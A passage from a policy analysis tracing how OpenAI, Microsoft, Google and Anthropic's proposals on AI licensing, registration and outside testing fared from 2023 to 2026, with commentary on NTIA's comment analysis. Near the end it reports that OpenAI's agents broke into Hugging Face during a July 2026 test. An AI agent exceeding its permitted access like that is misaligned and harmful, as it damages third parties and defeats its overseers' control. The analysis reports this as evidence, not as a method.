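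Platformer also counted uses of the word "safety" in the 2025 submissions. It appeared once each in OpenAI's and Google's, not at all in Meta's, and in Anthropic's only in references to the AI Safety Institute. Platformer gave no figures for 2023, but OpenAI's NTIA filing from that year contains the word nine times, including in "safety-focused" and "safety-critical", although it is less than half as long as its 2025 submission.

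The drop from nine uses of "safety" to one doesn't measure a decline in warnings about catastrophe. Two of the nine refer to "trust and safety", the industry's term for work such as removing abusive content. Only "risks to public safety" and the comparison with "safety-critical" industries come from the licensing passage. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a text analysis of OpenAI's website and publications, reports that use of "safety" on the website rose fivefold in 2023–2024 and that the word was still prominent there in mid-2025. OpenAI was still using the word on its website but had largely stopped using it when writing to an administration that disliked it.

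The same study shows that comparing word counts across years can also mislead because a word's meaning can change. OpenAI's earlier uses of "policy" often came from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems, where the word means the rule a system follows to choose its actions. Later uses were mostly about governance, so a graph of the word's frequency would combine two unrelated subjects.

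One way to reduce such errors is to grade the content of each mention. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of AI disclosures in companies' annual reports, distinguishes reports that merely mention a risk from those that discuss it substantively. It found that the volume of AI risk disclosure had grown since 2023, while the proportions of weak, moderate and substantive reports had stayed broadly the same. In the NTIA filings, this approach would give a low grade to Anthropic's passing use of "existential" and a much higher one to its proposed tests for self-copying, although they contain no explicit term.

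NTIA assessed the comments qualitatively in *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024), describing views shared by a "significant plurality (if not majority)" of commenters. An employee had read every comment, so this assessment probably reflects what commenters meant better than a keyword search would. But the quoted phrase is too vague to check, and NTIA didn't say how many commenters held each view.

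### What individuals told NTIA

Most comments in the NTIA docket came from individuals, whose concerns were very different from the AI companies'. *The need for trust*, by Imbue, itself an AI developer, analysed about 1,200 of these comments.

It first asked a language model to identify the concerns in each comment, but found yes-or-no questions more reliable. For instance, a researcher might ask whether the writer describes a harm they have personally experienced. The result is the percentage of comments with a "yes", so a long comment counts no more than a short one. This works well for hundreds of short comments with similar complaints, but it would be a poor way to compare four companies, because a "yes" to "Does the company mention dangerous capabilities?" would make OpenAI and Anthropic look identical.

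Imbue checked the model's answers against two sets of human answers, one from its own staff and a much larger one from crowdworkers. It then revised the questions and the instructions to the model. For example, it first asked about loss of privacy and misuse of data together, but got more reliable answers when it asked about privacy alone. The model had trouble with comments that contained graphics or were not in English.

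Imbue found that:

- three quarters of the comments called for AI regulation, and 16% suggested that regulating AI would be difficult
- two thirds described harm to a group of people, and 9% described harm to the writer
- intellectual property and personal economic losses were the most common concerns
- misinformation, deepfakes and the alignment of AI with human values came up much less often, and so did discrimination

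Many individuals and some companies therefore wanted new rules, but they had different harms in mind. OpenAI's licensing proposal would not help an illustrator who loses work to an image generator already on sale. Anthropic's interests could even conflict with the illustrator's on intellectual property. Anthropic told NTIA that the goals behind existing copyright law did not apply to AI, and suggested that new laws might give ownership of AI-generated works to the system's developer, its user or both.

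These percentages don't describe the American public. About 21% of the commenters called themselves artists, while artists make up 1.6% of the US workforce. Imbue acknowledged that people who chose to comment were probably more worried than others. It also pointed out that NTIA belongs to the Commerce Department, which may have encouraged people to write about their incomes. Carvão and colleagues called the 2025 comments a "representative snapshot" of American opinion, even though those commenters had also volunteered.

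Imbue published its code and described its methods, so other researchers can check its work. It repeatedly adjusted its questions and instructions to improve agreement with the human answers. If it used the same answers to judge the final version, the agreement could look better than it would on new comments. Imbue gave a similar warning that a model's success on one set of data may not carry over to another.

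Imbue also had a stake in the debate. In its comment to NTIA, it criticised the industry's accountability proposals and argued that companies should not have too much influence over the rules meant to restrain them. In *Where are the good policy ideas?*, an earlier analysis of more than 1,450 submissions, it concluded that many proposals were unlikely to work and rarely matched the harms they were supposed to prevent. Reaching that conclusion takes far more judgment than counting how many people called themselves artists, and a second coder from a company with different interests might have disagreed.

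## What became of the 2023 proposals, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 the companies proposed licences for the most capable models, registration of large training runs and testing by outsiders, but disagreed about who should oversee AI. NTIA gave the first official response in its March 2024 report on the consultation. It adopted parts of what the companies wanted but could only make recommendations.

### NTIA's recommendations

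Goodman, the report's principal author, describes accountability as a chain. Developers disclose information about a system, evaluators use it to test the system, and regulators, courts or customers impose consequences if the results are bad. Each of the eight recommendations strengthens part of this chain.

| Type | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Guidance | Guidelines for audits and auditors; standard disclosures about AI systems; advice on how liability law applies to AI |
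| Support | People and tools, including test data, computing power and federal specialists; research on testing |
| Requirements | Independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems, as needed; more government capacity to handle risks that cross sectors; sound AI practices as a condition of federal contracts and grants |

NTIA mostly cited the four companies' comments in footnotes, as examples of particular views. It cited OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic for the idea that highly capable models deserve extra scrutiny, and Google for hub-and-spoke oversight. It cited Microsoft's May blueprint, rather than its June filing, for the company's support for a new regulator. This suggests that Microsoft hadn't repeated the idea in June.

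NTIA quoted OpenAI's support for licensing, but also listed the company among commenters who thought voluntary commitments were enough for matters such as testing before release. That listing overstates OpenAI's position, because the company had seen a role for such commitments until new laws took full effect.

NTIA treated licensing as a form of mandatory certification before release. It thought certifying every AI system would be impractical, but reported that some commenters strongly supported licensing high-risk foundation models, or at least reviewing them in depth. SaferAI, a nonprofit, wanted most risk assessment done before training because it thought training itself could be dangerous.

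Commenters raised objections to licensing beyond the familiar concern that it would protect incumbents. Trail of Bits, a security firm, warned that definitions of AI were so broad that a general licensing scheme would impede ordinary software. Another commenter, ICLE, pointed out that a company might have to wait for permission to correct errors in a product already on sale. Exempting urgent fixes could avoid this delay, but regulators would then need a way to tell a repair from a new capability.

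NTIA concluded that the benefits of proof before release had to be balanced against keeping market entry easy. It did not recommend licensing by name, but its list of useful tasks for a cross-sector body includes "pre-release review and certification" for high-risk systems or models. That would be licensing by NTIA's own definition if certification were mandatory. NTIA also suggested considering premarket review like the Food and Drug Administration's for medical devices.

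NTIA was cautious about severe risk. It said that commenters supported licensing "usually as a way of addressing alleged catastrophic risks", and by writing "alleged" it avoided endorsing their fears. Its list of representative harms includes obstacles to reliable human control and bad actors who acquire dangerous capacities, but no particular weapon. Even so, it expected some audit standards to cover dangerous capabilities in foundation models.

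NTIA recommended national registries of high-risk deployments and of audits, and a database of incidents. None of these would record a training run before it started. NTIA may have seen little need for that, because President Biden's executive order already required developers of the most capable models to report to the government.

NTIA was firmer on outside testing. It urged policymakers not to rely entirely on voluntary practices and wanted agencies to require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed. It acknowledged that there were too few auditors and standards to do this everywhere at once, so some requirements might have to start later.

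Anthropic had told NTIA that good outside testing services should exist before external red teaming became compulsory, but NTIA thought a requirement would help the auditing industry mature. Requiring audits first would avoid an indefinite wait but could produce a rush of superficial audits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's technology centre estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a group of certification specialists called the costs modest relative to development costs.

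### The March 2024 comments on open model weights

The companies had another chance to ask for regulation in February 2024. Biden's order had called for a report on powerful models whose weights are widely available, and NTIA (2024) requested comments for it. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all replied on 27 March. The consultation was about open release, so a company that didn't mention licences may still have supported them.

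OpenAI thought developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess catastrophic risk and, if it was high, put safeguards in place before release. In 2023 it had described risk assessments and safeguards as possible duties of a licensee. Now it recommended much the same precautions without asking for licensing, registration or a regulator to enforce them. It also strongly supported the "voluntary innovation-friendly and science-first approach" of the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST.

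OpenAI justified the cost threshold by comparing the cost of testing with the cost of the model. For example, a $3 million assessment would add 1% to the cost of a $300 million model but double the cost of a $3 million one. OpenAI also thought cheaper models were much less likely to pose catastrophic risks, and it did not expect their developers to make such assessments.

The company gave more attention than before to protecting society from models that others might release. It expected today's most advanced capabilities to spread widely in time, whatever any one developer did. A developer that found a severe danger could give defenders time to prepare by warning infrastructure providers or temporarily limiting access. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA could make biological attacks harder without any change to an AI model. These measures would help even against a developer in a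 country with no licensing law, but defenders might not have enough warning to put them in place.

Microsoft (2024) recommended mainly voluntary frameworks for releasing models, and thought that directly regulating open-source development would probably hamper research. It made an exception for models that could generate chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear content in a way that threatens safety. It said these capabilities might trigger "licensing of the model or the environment running it", or export restrictions.

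Microsoft reasoned that wide distribution mainly affects the probability of harm, so for most risks a developer can reduce the danger by releasing a model gradually. But if the possible harm is large enough, the model may need strict rules even when few people can use it.

This licensing proposal was narrower than Microsoft's in 2023, when it wanted a new regulator to license highly capable models generally. Microsoft now suggested that the appropriate existing agency, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear risks, should define the dangerous capabilities. The two ideas are compatible, but the later one is closer to Google's hub-and-spoke approach. Microsoft also pointed out that small models such as its Phi-2 could outperform much larger ones, which is a problem for any rule that uses a model's size to identify danger.

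Google's filing changed the most in its treatment of severe risk. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) discussed hacking tools, CBRN threats and autonomous replication, none of which featured in press coverage of the company's 2023 filing. Google thought some future models might be dangerous enough to justify "a presumption against the open release of their weights". Developers might first have to offer their most capable models through an API for an extended period without a major safety incident.

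Google had already tested its open Gemma models for these dangers. Testers fine-tuned a base model to make it as likely as possible to do undesirable things, then measured how close it came to a dangerous capability. Google did not find the results worrying.

Google wanted policymakers, developers and others to set capability thresholds that would trigger more testing, stronger security or other safeguards. The government would have a crucial role in defining acceptable limits for CBRN threats. This resembles the risk threshold that Anthropic had proposed to NTIA, but one large difference is that Google did not propose letting a regulator halt a release. It warned the Commerce Department against restricting models before better definitions existed, particularly based on computing power alone.

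NTIA's eventual advice on open models was similarly cautious. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency recommended monitoring for risks without immediately restricting the largest open models. But it left room for compulsory audits and disclosures "if appropriate".

### Registration after the executive order

Registration of training runs came closer to becoming federal law than any other 2023 proposal. The reporting duty in Biden's order covered much of what Anthropic had wanted, but it lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *House Document 119-28* (The White House, 2025) contains his formal notice of the revocation to the Speaker of the House.

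The revocation ended developers' reports to the government, as SC Media explained. It also halted the proposed rulemaking, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*.

That rulemaking could have given the duty a firmer basis than a presidential order. A new president can revoke an order with a signature, but repealing a final regulation usually requires another round of notice and comment. A lasting registration requirement therefore needed a final rule or, better still, an act of Congress. The Biden administration had proposed one rule on reporting by frontier developers and another on cloud providers with foreign customers, but according to ARI, an advocacy group, it had finished neither when it left office.

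The guidance agencies had already published was less vulnerable. An industry representative told IAPP it would probably remain in place unless the agencies replaced it. But in a further order on 23 January, Trump told his advisers to identify actions under the old order that might obstruct the new policy, according to The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025).

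In its March 2025 filing on Trump's AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked the government to build up its own ability to test models for national security risks, which continued its 2023 request for investment in evaluation. It did not repeat its request for registration of training runs.

States took up some of the same ideas. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, uses the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold that Anthropic had suggested to NTIA. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to register each training run.

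New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026). Anthropic's proposal was meant to let officials know when a developer was about to train a more dangerous model. Officials can use registration to identify which developers to supervise, but they won't necessarily get that advance notice from it.

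### Outside testing without a federal mandate

Companies have accepted more outside testing since 2023, but mostly through voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before release. The agreements gave the government a chance to find dangers early, but no power to stop a release.

Anthropic went further in September 2026, when Dario Amodei proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies and Anthropic committed to doing so. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) that Altman had pledged OpenAI would match the commitment.

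Anthropic had told NTIA that outsiders need better access and more help from company staff to test a model properly. Embedded evaluators could solve that problem, but working alongside developers every day may make it harder for them to remain independent. Anthropic had asked in 2023 for a legal requirement. A voluntary arrangement starts sooner, but a company can end it when the evaluators become inconvenient.

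The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on voluntary action. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, as did Meta, Nvidia and xAI, but Microsoft did not. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Outside auditing therefore has official support, but the accord is not legally enforceable.

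### Licensing and the choice of overseer

By May 2025, Altman had reversed his position on licensing. The Washington Post reported that he told senators that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Two years earlier, a licensing agency had been the first reform he proposed to Senator Kennedy. In its March 2025 AI Action Plan filing, OpenAI had asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state AI laws.

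Microsoft's Brad Smith testified at the same hearing as Altman. He had told the Senate in 2023 that he supported licensing, but his written statement in 2025 focused on infrastructure, skills and exports. Google's position changed less, since it had already opposed a new AI regulator in its 2023 filing. In its Action Plan filing, it asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

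On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026), moving away from the voluntary partnership it had wanted in 2025. But mandatory rules can require tests, audits or disclosure without requiring permission to train or release a model, so the call was not by itself a return to licensing.

NTIA's report left the question of an overseer open, and it is still unsettled. By March 2024 OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were all recommending work with the AI Safety Institute, so all three supported a body similar to Google's proposed advisory hub, though it still had no power to regulate.

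When Trump signed the 2026 accord, he said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (October 2026). Putting an intelligence official in charge differs greatly from both the licensing agency that Microsoft had proposed and the sector regulators that Google preferred.

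### Politics or evidence?

One explanation for these changes is that companies asked for whatever the government seemed willing to consider. In 2023, senators proposed a new agency before Altman did. In 2025, President Trump had just revoked President Biden's AI order and was inviting ideas for American leadership in AI, and OpenAI asked for voluntary cooperation. The change also suited OpenAI, because what it had called future models in 2023 were becoming its products.

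The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. OpenAI had stopped mentioning licensing in its filings by early 2024, while Biden was still president. Trump's election can't explain that, though the narrower questions NIST and NTIA asked may. Nor does the election explain why OpenAI wanted mandatory rules in September 2026. Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026) reports that Trump rejected AI guardrails that same month.

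The other explanation is that companies responded to what they learned about the risks and regulation. By early 2024, OpenAI's biology study and Google's tests of Gemma had produced fairly reassuring results, and Microsoft had told NIST of its doubts about measurement. Companies then had reason to prefer research and flexible standards. The later call for mandatory rules came after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. METR described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

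This fits 2026 better than 2024. OpenAI's licensing proposal never covered GPT-4, so reassuring results from that model were a poor reason to drop the proposal. The difficulty of measuring risk is a better reason, but OpenAI had already acknowledged in 2023 that its proposal left many questions open.

Self-interest could also have contributed to the 2026 change. A national law might replace differing state requirements, as OpenAI had wanted in 2025, and a company under public scrutiny after an attack has reason to support regulation. But the evidence of danger had become much harder to dismiss, and OpenAI was asking for binding rules from an administration that preferred voluntary ones. Politics is the more convincing explanation for OpenAI's opposition to government approval in 2025, while the attack probably did more to prompt its call for mandatory rules a year later.
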